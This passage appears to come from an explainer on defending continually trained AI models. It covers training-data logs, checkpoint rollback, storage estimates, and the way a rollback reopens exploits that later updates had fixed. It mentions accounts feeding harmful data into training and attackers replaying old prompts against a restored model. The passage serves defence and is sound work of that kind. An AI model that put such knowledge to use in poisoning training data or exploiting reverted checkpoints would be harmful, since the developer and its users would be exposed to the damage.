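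Storing the log costs little. At 5 billion tokens per update and four bytes per token, a year's training data would take up about 35 terabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem, since those tokens include customers' code and conversations. If customers can have their data deleted, the developer may no longer be able to repeat the training exactly. A log also can't stop an attack in progress, although it can help the developer find other accounts that sent similar data.

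Rollback, which means returning to an older checkpoint, limits how long a fault can do damage. A developer could keep all 144 checkpoints from the past 30 days but only one per week from the rest of the year, about 190 in total. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, these would take up about 190 terabytes, roughly a ninth of the space needed for all the year's checkpoints. The drawback is a less precise search for faults that began more than a month ago.

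Rolling back also reopens vulnerabilities that later updates had fixed. Attackers who kept their old prompts can try them again, and some will notice that the system has changed back. Before serving an old checkpoint, the developer should test it against every exploit found since it was made and use a filter to block the ones that work. The developer can then retrain the model on examples of those exploits, using only trusted data.
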